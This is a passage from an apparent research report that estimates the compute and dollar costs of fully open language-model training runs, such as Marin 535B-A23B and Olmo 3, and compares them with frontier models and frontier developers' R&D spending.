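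The same problem affects published comparisons. Ai2 cites a cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from China. The draft estimates $12 million for its successor, V3.2, based on a total of about three million chip-hours, most of which were used for V3. The difference comes mainly from the hourly price. A cost figure is therefore not much use without the hourly price, the date and the number of chip-hours. The number of chip-hours remains useful after prices change.

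Renting a chip normally costs more than owning and running it, because the cloud company wants a profit and can't keep every machine busy. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* uses $2.21 per hour for each GPU in a GB200 system and $1.95 for the related B200, as of May 2026. These are the firm's estimates of what it costs a cloud company to own and run the machines. The draft gives $74 an hour for a server with eight B200s, or $9.25 per chip. That is the price of renting a single server by the hour, and a customer who rents hundreds of chips for months can expect a large discount.

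Outsiders estimating a run's cost often have to guess at details other than the price. *Puro-2B*, which compares the costs of small models, had to estimate the figure for MobileLLM-R1. That model's developers said they used 128 chips but didn't give the type, and they gave the length of the training phases only in whole days, so the estimate ranges from 30,720 to 43,008 chip-hours. For its own model, the Puro team used measured training time instead of the rule of thumb. Any project can report measured time by publishing the type and number of chips and the start and end of each stage, which its training log should already contain.

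### An estimate for Marin 535B-A23B

Marin's largest run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 768 GB200 chips. Training began about two weeks before 3 September and ended on 5 November, so it seems to have taken slightly less than the 80 days planned, according to Dial.

The estimates below use SemiAnalysis's ownership cost as the low price and the cloud price for the B200 as the high one. They are not figures from Marin.

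| Planned period | GPU-hours | At $2.21 | At $9.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, 25 days | 0.46 million | $1.0 million | $4.3 million |
| Training, 80 days | 1.47 million | $3.3 million | $13.6 million |
| Reserve, 15 days | 0.28 million | $0.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Total, 120 days | 2.21 million | $4.9 million | $20.5 million |

So the final run cost between about $3 million and $14 million. A long contract would probably put the cost in the lower half of that range. The chips were reserved for 50% longer than the training took, and someone had to pay for the extra days too.

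Dividing the FLOP by the GPU-hours gives about 470 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 19 percent of the 16-bit peak. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since the rule leaves out some of the work, especially in the phases with long texts. Tao and colleagues measured 858 trillion per GPU for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips. The comparison suggests that there was room for improvement, but it doesn't prove that Marin's software was half as good. Tao and colleagues used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, and their speed test left out the interruptions of a run that lasts months.

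Marin's developers had to decide how long to spend on that improvement before launch. With 80 days available for training, a week's delay leaves 73, so a week of tuning makes up for the lost time only if it speeds up training by at least 10 percent. A week on 768 chips also costs between $0.3 million and $1.2 million at the two prices. Alternatively, the team could start training and improve the software during the run, as it did when it introduced a new way of passing tokens between experts.

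### What fully open runs have cost

The table applies the method to the best-known fully open runs. It uses the draft's cloud price of $2.50 per A100-hour and Ai2's price of $2 per hour for the H100 and the closely related GH200. These prices are recent, so the figure for BLOOM is what its chip-hours would cost now rather than what they cost in 2022.

| Run | Tokens | Total FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost of the chips | Share of peak speed |
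|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B (history) | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.08 million A100, stated | $2.7 million, estimate | 32% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 11.2 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | 276,000 H100, stated | $0.55 million, estimate | 21% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion in the main phase | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.38 million H100, from stated days | $2.75 million, stated | 30% in the main phase |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 6 million GH200, stated | $12 million, estimate | 30% |
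| Marin 32B | 7.5 trillion, including discarded work | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 million H100 equivalent, estimate | $2.7 million, estimate | 30%, assumed |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.47 million GB200, estimate | $3.3 to $13.6 million, estimate | 19% |
| Open-1B | 400 billion | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 34,000 H100, from stated days | $68,000, estimate | 3% |

All the FLOP figures come from the rule of thumb, using the developers' token counts. Only the dollar figure for Olmo 3 comes from its developer, though BigScience valued the public computing grant for BLOOM at about 3 million euros, which is close to the estimate here.

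Marin 32B is the least certain entry in the table. The Google Open Source Blog describes a run that moved from Google's TPU v5p chips to the older v4, but gives no chip-hours. The table therefore estimates how long a run of the same size would have taken on H100s at the average speed of Olmo 3 32B, which has about as many parameters.

All the runs except Open-1B used between a fifth and a third of their chips' peak speed. Open-1B used a far smaller share because its exact arithmetic made training 6.7 times slower. Newer chips also make training much cheaper for the same amount of arithmetic. Olmo 3's run performed almost three times as much arithmetic as BLOOM's for about the same money.

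Some of Marin's other models cost less. Its first, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 12.75 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost around $1.2 million on H100s at Olmo 3's speed. Snowball took 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Feuer, its base version beats Marin 32B on the older model's launch tests with a tenth of the FLOP. Even if Snowball, a mixture of experts, ran at half the usual utilisation, its pretraining would cost about $0.5 million. Projects can evidently save a great deal by waiting a year and using a better recipe, though they learned that recipe from the earlier, more expensive runs.

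The cost of the largest K2-Horizon model is harder to estimate without its chip-hours. It has as many active parameters as Marin 535B-A23B and was trained on 17 trillion tokens before post-training, so it needed about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the Marin model.

### Where the money for Olmo 3 went

Ai2 prefers to report elapsed days because a single dollar figure doesn't show how a team uses its cluster. Olmo 3 Think 32B, the version trained to reason before it answers, took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation. Ai2 had reserved 1,024 H100s for the project, and using all of them for 56 days at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $2.75 million.

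| Stage | Days | H100s in use | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first part | 9.5 | 512 | 117,000 |
| Pretraining, second part | 35 | 1,024 | 860,000 |
| Midtraining, two runs in parallel | 1.5 | 1,024 | 37,000 |
| Training on long documents | 1 | 1,024 | 25,000 |
| Post-training | 9 | Up to 1,024 | Up to 221,000 |

These stages add up to at most 1.26 million H100-hours, while the dollar figure covers 1.38 million. The extra hours are for the half of the cluster that the first part of pretraining did not use. Ai2's method is fairer for a team that has reserved a whole cluster, but a team that rents chips only as needed could pay about $0.2 million less.

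Post-training took 16 percent of the days, although it involved little data. Ai2 explains that the theory of this stage is less developed, so it has to try several settings for each new model. For the first step, training on worked examples, it ran four learning rates side by side for 36 hours on 256 chips each, then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. The next step, training on preferences, needed 18 hours for a full set of trials but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to similar problems.

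After the release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. This added 113,000 H100-hours, which at the same price comes to $226,000, or 8 percent of the original bill. The score on IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions, rose by more than 20 points. A few extra weeks of pretraining would rarely produce so large a gain, which helps explain why developers now spend more of their money on the later stages.

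### What the final run leaves out

The $2.75 million for Olmo 3 32B covers only the use of a finished recipe. Ai2 developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32B model. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 alone would have taken about 214,000 H100-hours, or $0.43 million, at the speed Ai2 reports and without interruptions, and the many smaller trials cost extra.

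Ai2 has measured this overhead for its earlier models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) adds up the electricity, emissions and water involved in creating a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Development had about 50 percent of the environmental impact of the final training runs. The study didn't measure money, but most of the impact comes from running chips, so the figure is a reasonable guide to the extra computing.

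Other projects report similar proportions. Hugging Face counted 161,280 GPU-hours of experiments and debugging for SmolLM3, 58 percent of what the main run took. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mix of training data, reports experiments that took about 34,000 GPU-hours, but preliminary work and failed jobs brought the project's total to about 51,000, half as much again. According to the draft on the costs of AI, experiments and data generation can double the total. The best measurements support planning for an extra 50 percent of computing, but a project that is new to large runs should probably plan for an extra 100 percent.

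Marin 535B-A23B fits this pattern. The 25 days of preparation on the new chips equal 31 percent of the training time. Before that, Marin had tested much of the design in two mixture-of-experts runs and the largest Delphi run, which together used 13 percent as much compute as the final run. These figures exclude post-training, which is still to come. Snowball's post-training involved more than 100 models.

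Small experiments take little compute. In *LinMix*, a model with 30 million parameters took 0.2 GPU-hours to train on a billion tokens, and more than 3,000 such models took about 700 GPU-hours. The ten largest runs, with 4 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens each, took about 17,000 GPU-hours, half of the reported total. A project can therefore try hundreds of ideas on tiny models, but has to choose carefully which to test on larger ones.

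Evaluation also uses chips. Training and evaluation cannot always run at the same time, and a reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate text for every test question. Ai2 calls the repeated evaluations between stages a significant part of the total. In the step with worked examples, evaluation and merging took a quarter of the time.

Data processing is harder to price. Reading a web crawl and removing duplicates takes ordinary processors and a great deal of storage, while sorting pages or generating new text takes AI chips. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, compared with six for each token in training. Generating a trillion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model therefore takes at least 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, about 6 percent of the arithmetic used to train Olmo 3 32B. The share of chip-hours is higher, because chips usually run at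 much lower utilisation when generating text than when training. In projects that generate trillions of tokens, data can become one of the largest items in the budget.

Salaries add to the cost of an open run. Marin had ten full-time staff in September 2026. If each costs $300,000 a year with taxes and overheads, a cautious assumption for engineers whom commercial laboratories also want to hire, the team costs $3 million a year, about as much as the low estimate for its largest run. The *Olmo 3* report lists 30 core contributors and more than 30 other authors. Not all of them worked full-time on it, but their pay could easily have exceeded the $2.75 million for the chips.

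A small team saves money but makes a run riskier. Hall concludes from Marin 32B that one full-time person is not enough to look after a large run on borrowed machines. The failed repairs and the repeated cooldown in that run used roughly $0.4 million of computing at Ai2's price. More staff might have prevented some of that waste, but an extra engineer for a year would have cost almost as much.

### What openness itself costs

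Most of these costs would be the same for a closed model. Openness adds the cost of storing and distributing the material, preparing it so that outsiders can use it, and checking that publication is legal.

Large cloud companies charge roughly $20 to $25 a month to store a terabyte. Storing the 24 terabytes of token files for the Dolma 3 mix would cost about $6,600 a year. Storing K2-Horizon's 21.6 terabytes of data and the 50 terabytes of checkpoints for its largest model would cost about $20,000 a year. Marin 535B-A23B needs more space per checkpoint. Its weights take up about 1.1 terabytes at 16 bits each, and a checkpoint from which someone could resume training takes up about 4.3 terabytes, assuming 32-bit weights and one running average per weight. Storing a hundred of these larger checkpoints would cost about $120,000 a year. Storage is a small part of the cost of the run, but the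 expense continues for as long as the project wants outsiders to be able to check its work.

Downloads can cost far more than storage. Cloud companies typically charge $50 to $90 for each terabyte that leaves their network, so each full download of the Dolma 3 mix would cost $1,200 to $2,200. A thousand downloads would cost about as much as the training run. Open projects avoid this bill mostly by hosting their files on Hugging Face, which does not charge per download. Without such a host, a project could ask users to pay for the transfer or encourage them to start with a sample. Ai2's 150-billion-token sample would be only 0.6 terabytes.

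To release the material, someone has to remove passwords and private addresses from the code, write instructions, test them on a machine outside the project, and answer questions afterwards. If this takes one person half a year, it costs $150,000 at the salary assumed above. Teams that work in public from the start, as Marin does, spread this work over the whole project, but they have to write for outsiders every day, which takes time that a closed team can spend on the model.

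The cost of legal review depends on the data. A project that uses only openly licensed text pays lawyers to settle the licensing rules and staff to check the sources, while one that publishes web text must handle removal requests for years. Licence restrictions can also require extra computing, as when Ai2 remade a mathematics dataset because of its licence. A closed developer might have used the existing version without disclosing it.

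Storage, preparation and a modest legal budget probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars in total for a large project, as long as someone else pays for the downloads. For a project on the scale of Marin 535B-A23B, this would be less than a tenth of the spending on chips and staff. For a small model like Open-1B, preparing the release could easily cost more than training. These estimates exclude bitwise reproducibility, which would multiply the chip bill several times at the slowdown measured for Open-1B.

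Openness also brings in some free work. Feuer reports that Snowball was the first Marin model to which researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford made substantial contributions. One at Berkeley produced versions that were better at using the command line, another helped with the reinforcement learning software, and a researcher at the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany taught the model to correct its mistakes. Three volunteers do not replace a staff of ten, but at the assumed salary they need to save the team only six months of work in total to cover the cost of preparing the release.

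### Who pays

No fully open project in the table pays for its training by selling access to the model. Governments, foundations and companies fund the training, often by providing chips.

Marin has depended on two donors in succession. Google provided the computing for the earlier models through its TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers free use of its chips, beginning with 512 cores for the first model. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation then paid for the 535-billion-parameter run. Open Athena gives no dollar value for the gift, but Hall says the gift supports Marin's computing over the coming year. If it covered the same 768 chips for twelve months, it would amount to 6.7 million GPU-hours, worth about $15 million at SemiAnalysis's ownership cost. Open Athena, a non-profit founded in 2024 by the investor David Siegel and three others, employs all of Marin's full-time engineers.

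Ai2 also relies on both public and corporate money. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation announced $75 million for a five-year project led by Ai2 to build open models for science, and NVIDIA added $77 million. Together that is about $30 million a year, or eleven times the chip cost of Olmo 3 32B. The project covers much more than one model, including staff and image models, so this comparison is a poor guide to how many large runs Ai2 can afford. Still, a multi-year grant lets an institute plan further ahead than a gift for a single run.

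The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL trained the Apertus models with the national supercomputing centre on Alps, a public machine. BLOOM likewise used the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. Since the state has already bought the machine, the project does not get a $12 million bill for computing time, but other researchers cannot use the chips during training. Apertus 70B took about 6 million GPU-hours, enough for more than a hundred projects the size of *LinMix*.

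The Institute of Foundation Models, which makes the K2 models, is part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The government of Abu Dhabi founded and funds the university. Because the institute has a single wealthy sponsor, it does not have to apply for chips for each training run, but one government could end the largest released series of fully open models by changing its priorities.

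### How fragile the funding is

Donated computing can create extra engineering work. Marin 32B began on preemptible chips, which the owner may take back at any time for paying customers. When fewer became available, the team moved to older chips with less memory and had to change how the program stored intermediate results. For the next large run, it had to move all its software from Google's chips and cloud to NVIDIA's chips at the cloud company CoreWeave, which Hall lists among the main tasks before the launch. A commercial laboratory would weigh such a move against the price of staying, but Marin had to use the computing it was given.

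Donors gain from the arrangement too. Google's blog post about Marin 32B, written from the project's point of view, praises the reliability of Google's chips and software at length. NVIDIA benefits when open projects write training programs for its hardware, and the new version of Olmo-core, Ai2's training program, relies on several NVIDIA technologies for moving data and 8-bit arithmetic. There is no sign that either company has influenced what Marin or Ai2 publishes. But Marin's largest run and much of Ai2's budget now depend on NVIDIA or the family of its chief executive, so a change of mind there could affect both of the main American projects.

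Funding also does not guarantee that staff stay. Ai2 lost several leading members of the Olmo team, and by June 2026 outsiders were questioning whether the series had a future. The October 2026 report by Tao and colleagues confirms how serious the departures were. It marks five of its eleven authors as having done the work while at Ai2. They are the lead developer; Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh and Tyler Romero, who were core contributors to Olmo 3; and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, the last-named author of the *Olmo 3* report.

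The same report is evidence that the work did not stop in June. Ai2 rebuilt its training software for mixture-of-experts models and measured its speed with up to 1.2 trillion parameters. A short experimental test of capacity reached 2.38 trillion, while the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. However, the report describes software and speed measurements but no new Olmo model, and much of the work may date from before the departures. It shows that Ai2 was still willing to publish, but not whether the remaining team can carry out a run of that size.

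Full openness limits the damage when a team breaks up. Another group can continue from Olmo 3's data, code and checkpoints, and former staff can keep using their own work at a new employer or university. With a closed model, most of that knowledge would stay with a company or disappear. But files remain available only while someone hosts them, and departing engineers take with them their unwritten knowledge of how to keep a large cluster running. A project should therefore set aside money for hosting before the run begins. For a release like K2-Horizon's, that might be $200,000 for ten years of storage. The project should also place a second copy with a library or public archive that does not depend on the same donor.

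## Comparing the cost with a frontier run

Marin's largest run cost between about $3 million and $14 million in chip time. Developers seldom publish the chip-hours or token counts needed to do the same calculation for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Comparisons therefore depend on outsiders' estimates, which are much less certain than the figures for open models.

### How outsiders estimate frontier costs

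Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power and money behind AI. If a developer has disclosed the model's size and token count, or the size of the cluster and the length of the run, the calculation is the same as for an open model. For several models, developers have disclosed too little, so the institute infers the training compute from benchmark scores. This method works badly if a developer has found a way to reach the same score with less compute, a saving that a cost comparison should show.

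The most detailed study of the dollar costs is now mainly of historical interest, but its methods are still useful. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, examined 41 models published up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Their preferred method treats the cost of a run as the value that the hardware loses while the run occupies it:

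cost ≈ V × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32.

V is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of the servers and network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The factor 0.32 comes from how quickly newer chips reduce the value of old ones. Electricity is an additional cost. For example, if a developer uses 1,000 chips worth $30,000 each for 90 days, the chips lose about $2.4 million in value, or $1.10 per chip-hour, although they cost $30 million to buy.

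The second method uses cloud rental prices and gave estimates about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues consider these estimates too high for most frontier developers, which own their chips or have private rental agreements.

With the first method, the most expensive models in the study were OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million to buy, so a laboratory with $40 million could have trained the model only on borrowed machines. Most fully open projects also borrow their machines.

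The cost of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud prices grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. If this growth continued, the most expensive run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, computing hardware 47 to 64 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. The staff figures are rough because the researchers counted the people listed on each paper and assumed that a typical contributor had spent a fifth of their working time on the model. They think the 49 percent for Gemini Ultra is probably too high, because Google listed 941 contributors and its own chips cost it relatively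 little. The study leaves out the cost of buying data and of the buildings that house the cluster.

Growth seems to have been faster since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The two rates are consistent, because the chip performance a dollar buys has risen by about 49 percent a year, and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

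In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive known run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026, which would put it near $400 million. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought it to about $740 million. The difference may be because developers moved money from single large runs to other work, or because they trained more expensive models about which too little is known.

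### The gap in computation

FLOP figures are the best starting point for a comparison because they don't depend on rental prices or chip ownership. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news article, Marin planned its largest run at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 18.75 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 18 trillion tokens of the finished run. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the frontier estimates, so the table uses Marin's planned figure.

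| Model | Release of weights | Total FLOP | Multiple of Marin 535B-A23B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowball | Fully open | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.04 |
| Trinity Large | Open-weight | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 |
| Marin 535B-A23B | Fully open | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open-weight | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 |
| Inkling | Open-weight | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 7 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 to 19 |
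| Grok 4 | Closed | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 185 |

The figures for the open-weight models come from applying the rule of thumb to the developers' own counts, and those for the closed models are outside estimates. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that Inkling, a model from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

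Marin's largest run used about a seventh of the computation of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, or about 185 times as much as Marin's. If frontier compute grows fivefold each year, that gap corresponds to a little over three years. Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, so Marin's run was about the size of a frontier run in early 2022. Open Athena says the scale "approaches the frontier", which is generous by this measure.

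The comparison with Grok 4 is slightly uneven because Marin's figure covers pretraining, while Grok 4 is a reasoning model that also went through extensive reinforcement learning. Adding post-training to Marin's total would narrow the gap too little to matter.

We found no estimate of the training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Extending the trend from Grok 4 to November 2026 would give about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 1,600 times Marin's run, but this would be a guess, because successive flagship models do not always use more compute. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it could improve the model faster through post-training. More is known about the size of the available machines. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Marin's 768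 chips have a combined peak speed equal to about 1,900 H100s, roughly 1/800 of that capacity.

### The gap in final-run dollars

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a useful frontier model for a cost comparison because there is evidence about the cluster that trained it. Epoch AI used satellite images and other evidence to estimate that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a total of $130 million, the high values $1.2 billion, and the middle of each range about $390 million.

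This is 29 times the high estimate for Marin's run and almost 120 times the low one. The high estimate includes no discount for a long contract, so the true ratio is probably well above 29.

GPT-4's $40 million cost is about 12 times the low estimate for Marin. Both figures reflect the cost of owning the chips. But GPT-4 used only about seven times as much computation, so each operation cost less for Marin, which used newer chips.

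### The gap in development cost

The final training run is a small part of a frontier developer's compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs of released models at 9.6 percent of that $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models OpenAI never released.

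The $5 billion figure is uncertain. It comes from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the end of the year. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research spending was spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion. If research is counted at $1 billion instead, the final runs would still make up only about 12 percent of the total.

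Denain and Wu could check whether OpenAI was unusual because two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | R&D compute | Share of final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

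Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. All three percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments waste more chip time than long runs do.

These results suggest that the earlier study underestimated the cost of development. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run, whereas the shares in the table imply spending 4 to 10 times the cost of that run. Part of the difference arises because the earlier multiple covers work towards one model, while the later shares cover everything a company's researchers did with its chips, including unsuccessful projects.

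Fully open projects appear to spend a much smaller share of their compute on experiments than frontier companies do. Ai2 and Hugging Face spent about half as much compute on development as on the final run, so the final run took roughly two thirds of the total. According to Huxiu, the last set of trial models for Marin's 535-billion-parameter run had 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters and used only about 1 percent of the final run's compute. This pattern fits Denain and Wu's argument that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments of their own because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. The pair's own data are too limited to confirm this, since Z.ai is also behind and spends about as large a share on experiments as OpenAI does. The open projects give the argument some support, but they may also have counted less of their research.

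### How people misread DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run at $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Its technical report stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. Many people still took it for the full cost of developing a model, and commentators compared it with the total budgets of American laboratories.

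If final runs took the same share of computing at DeepSeek as at MiniMax or OpenAI, the $5.6 million would be part of a research bill of $25 million to $58 million, before salaries. This is only an illustration, because those companies' shares cover about a year's work on several models. The fair frontier comparison for the published figure is another final run, such as GPT-4.5's, which cost roughly $390 million, about 70 times as much.

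Some critics doubted that DeepSeek V3's final training run cost only about $6 million, but Marin's run gives that figure some independent support. DeepSeek V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so its run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Marin's. Marin's run cost $3 million to $14 million, and anyone can read its logs. Marin used newer chips, so the comparison isn't exact, but about $6 million is plausible for a final run of this size.

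The best evidence on what current frontier developers spend on development comes from Anthropic's IPO filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the cost of serving customers and an upper estimate for free use of Claude leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about $33 million a day, for training, research and the company's internal use of its own models.

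Marin's comparable spending over its year was probably between $9 million and $25 million. This is the cost of having the new chips for 120 days, plus about $3 million for staff and $1 million for earlier large runs. Anthropic therefore spends more on research computing in an average day than Marin spends on chips and people in a year. The difference for any one model is smaller, because Anthropic's spending covers several models and its employees' everyday use of Claude.

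The difference is also growing. Anthropic's compute spending for all purposes reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Compute is only part of the company's costs, making up $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

### A small laboratory's $20 million

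Arcee AI, a small American start-up, built its Trinity Large model without donated chips. The model is a mixture of experts with about 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that Arcee used 2,048 NVIDIA B300 chips for 33 days and that the project cost roughly $20 million, about half the money the company had raised from investors.

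The 33-day run used 1.6 million GPU-hours, so if it had cost the full $20 million, Arcee AI would have paid more than $12 per GPU-hour. That is several times what SemiAnalysis estimates a cloud company pays to own and run similar chips, so the $20 million almost certainly covers more than the final run. Arcee says the 33 days were for pretraining only and did not include training on longer texts or post-training. It also trained two smaller models first to test the recipe, and more than 8 trillion of its 17 trillion training tokens were synthetic, which cost money to generate. Even if Arcee paid $4 per GPU-hour, the final run would have cost $6.5 million, about a third of the total.

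A company in this position takes a different kind of risk from a lab with donated chips. Arcee's early training runs failed because some of the model's experts stopped receiving any tokens. Arcee fixed this by making six changes at once, including a new way of balancing the experts, because it had no time to test them separately. The main run was then stable, but outsiders can't tell which of the changes were necessary. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says in its introduction to an interview with Arcee's leaders that the company went "all-in" on the run and built its training team in six months.

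Trinity Large is an open-weight model, but its training data are private. Arcee has released a version trained without instruction data or the usual final learning-rate decay, which gives researchers a cleaner starting point than most companies offer. For a fully open project, the $20 million is a better guide to the whole cost than the cost of any single run compared earlier. Publishing the data, logs and checkpoints would add perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars.

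### What the smaller sum buys

On some tests, models built for a few million or tens of millions of dollars come close to much more expensive ones. In its own model card, Arcee compared the reasoning version of Trinity Large with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On PinchBench, a test of agents that carry out tasks with software tools, Trinity scored 91.9 and Claude 93.3. The gap was wider on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where Trinity scored 76.3 and Claude 89.2, so Trinity got more than twice as many questions wrong. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

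Snowball is the best-measured recent model from a fully open project. Feuer estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The estimate is based on Marin's ranking of the models on each benchmark in a fixed, public set. Snowball's average rank was 8.13 (lower is better), compared with 8.93 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS came out in August 2025, almost fifteen months before Snowball.

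Two models in the ranking must differ by 4.14 ranks for the difference to be statistically significant, so Snowball is in effect tied with many of its rivals. Marin chose the benchmarks and ran the tests, although its policy is public and others can repeat the tests. In a second comparison, which adjusts for training compute, Snowball had the best average rank, at 5.18. Feuer does not rely on this result, because Snowball's lead over the next model was not statistically significant and the adjustment method is immature. If the result holds up, Snowball lags mainly because it had less compute.

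Epoch AI made a different comparison in May 2026 and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. It compared the best models in each group, whatever their size, and the leading open-weight models are not fully open. Those four months can't be added to Snowball's nine to fifteen to estimate how far fully open models trail the frontier, because Snowball's lag was measured among small models. Snowball has only 2 billion active parameters and used about 1/4,000 of Grok 4's training compute, so its lag is weak evidence of the gap between the best fully open model and the best closed one.

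The largest K2-Horizon model would be a better test, because its training run took roughly 20 times as much computation as Snowball's. But it seems to have no independent evaluations, and its developers' own scores could not settle the question, because small changes in prompts and settings can move a result by more than the gap between neighbouring models. Marin 535B-A23B finished pretraining only in November and has not yet had most of its post-training. The gap between fully open models and the frontier in late 2026 is therefore unknown. Measuring it for the largest open models would require an outside group to test these two under the same rules as their closed rivals.

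A lag measured in months may also not show how much the gap matters in practice. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier, so a four-month lag is about 5 points. Customers still paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, when anyone could download models only a few months behind. Some paid for reliability, support or convenience, but many evidently thought the better model was worth the price.

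A single score can also hide a model's weaknesses. When it came out, Inkling was the highest-ranked American open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 41 points against 24 for the larger version of GPT-OSS. It did well on agent tasks, but The Decoder reports a hallucination rate of 63 percent, so a buyer who needs accurate facts would rank the models differently.

### Why cheap runs depend on expensive ones

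The small sums in this comparison were spent reaching a capability that another developer had reached first. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly as chips and training recipes improve, as Snowball's lead over the more expensive Marin 32B shows. Meanwhile, the cost of advancing the frontier has kept rising. A cheap model that matches last year's leader is good evidence that the leader's capability has become cheap to reproduce, but it doesn't show that the leader's developer wasted money.

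Much of what laboratories behind the frontier learn costs them nothing. Denain and Wu mention published papers, rumours and the knowledge that something is possible, which helps a laboratory decide where to concentrate. Other laboratories may not need to repeat an experiment that cost OpenAI $10 million.

Like Ai2 with Olmo 3, developers behind the frontier also train on the output of stronger models, but their accounts don't include the cost of developing those models. Thinking Machines used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to help generate data for Inkling. Anthropic reports a much more aggressive case, in which MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A fair estimate of what such a model cost would include some share of the teacher model's development, but nobody has a good method for calculating that share.

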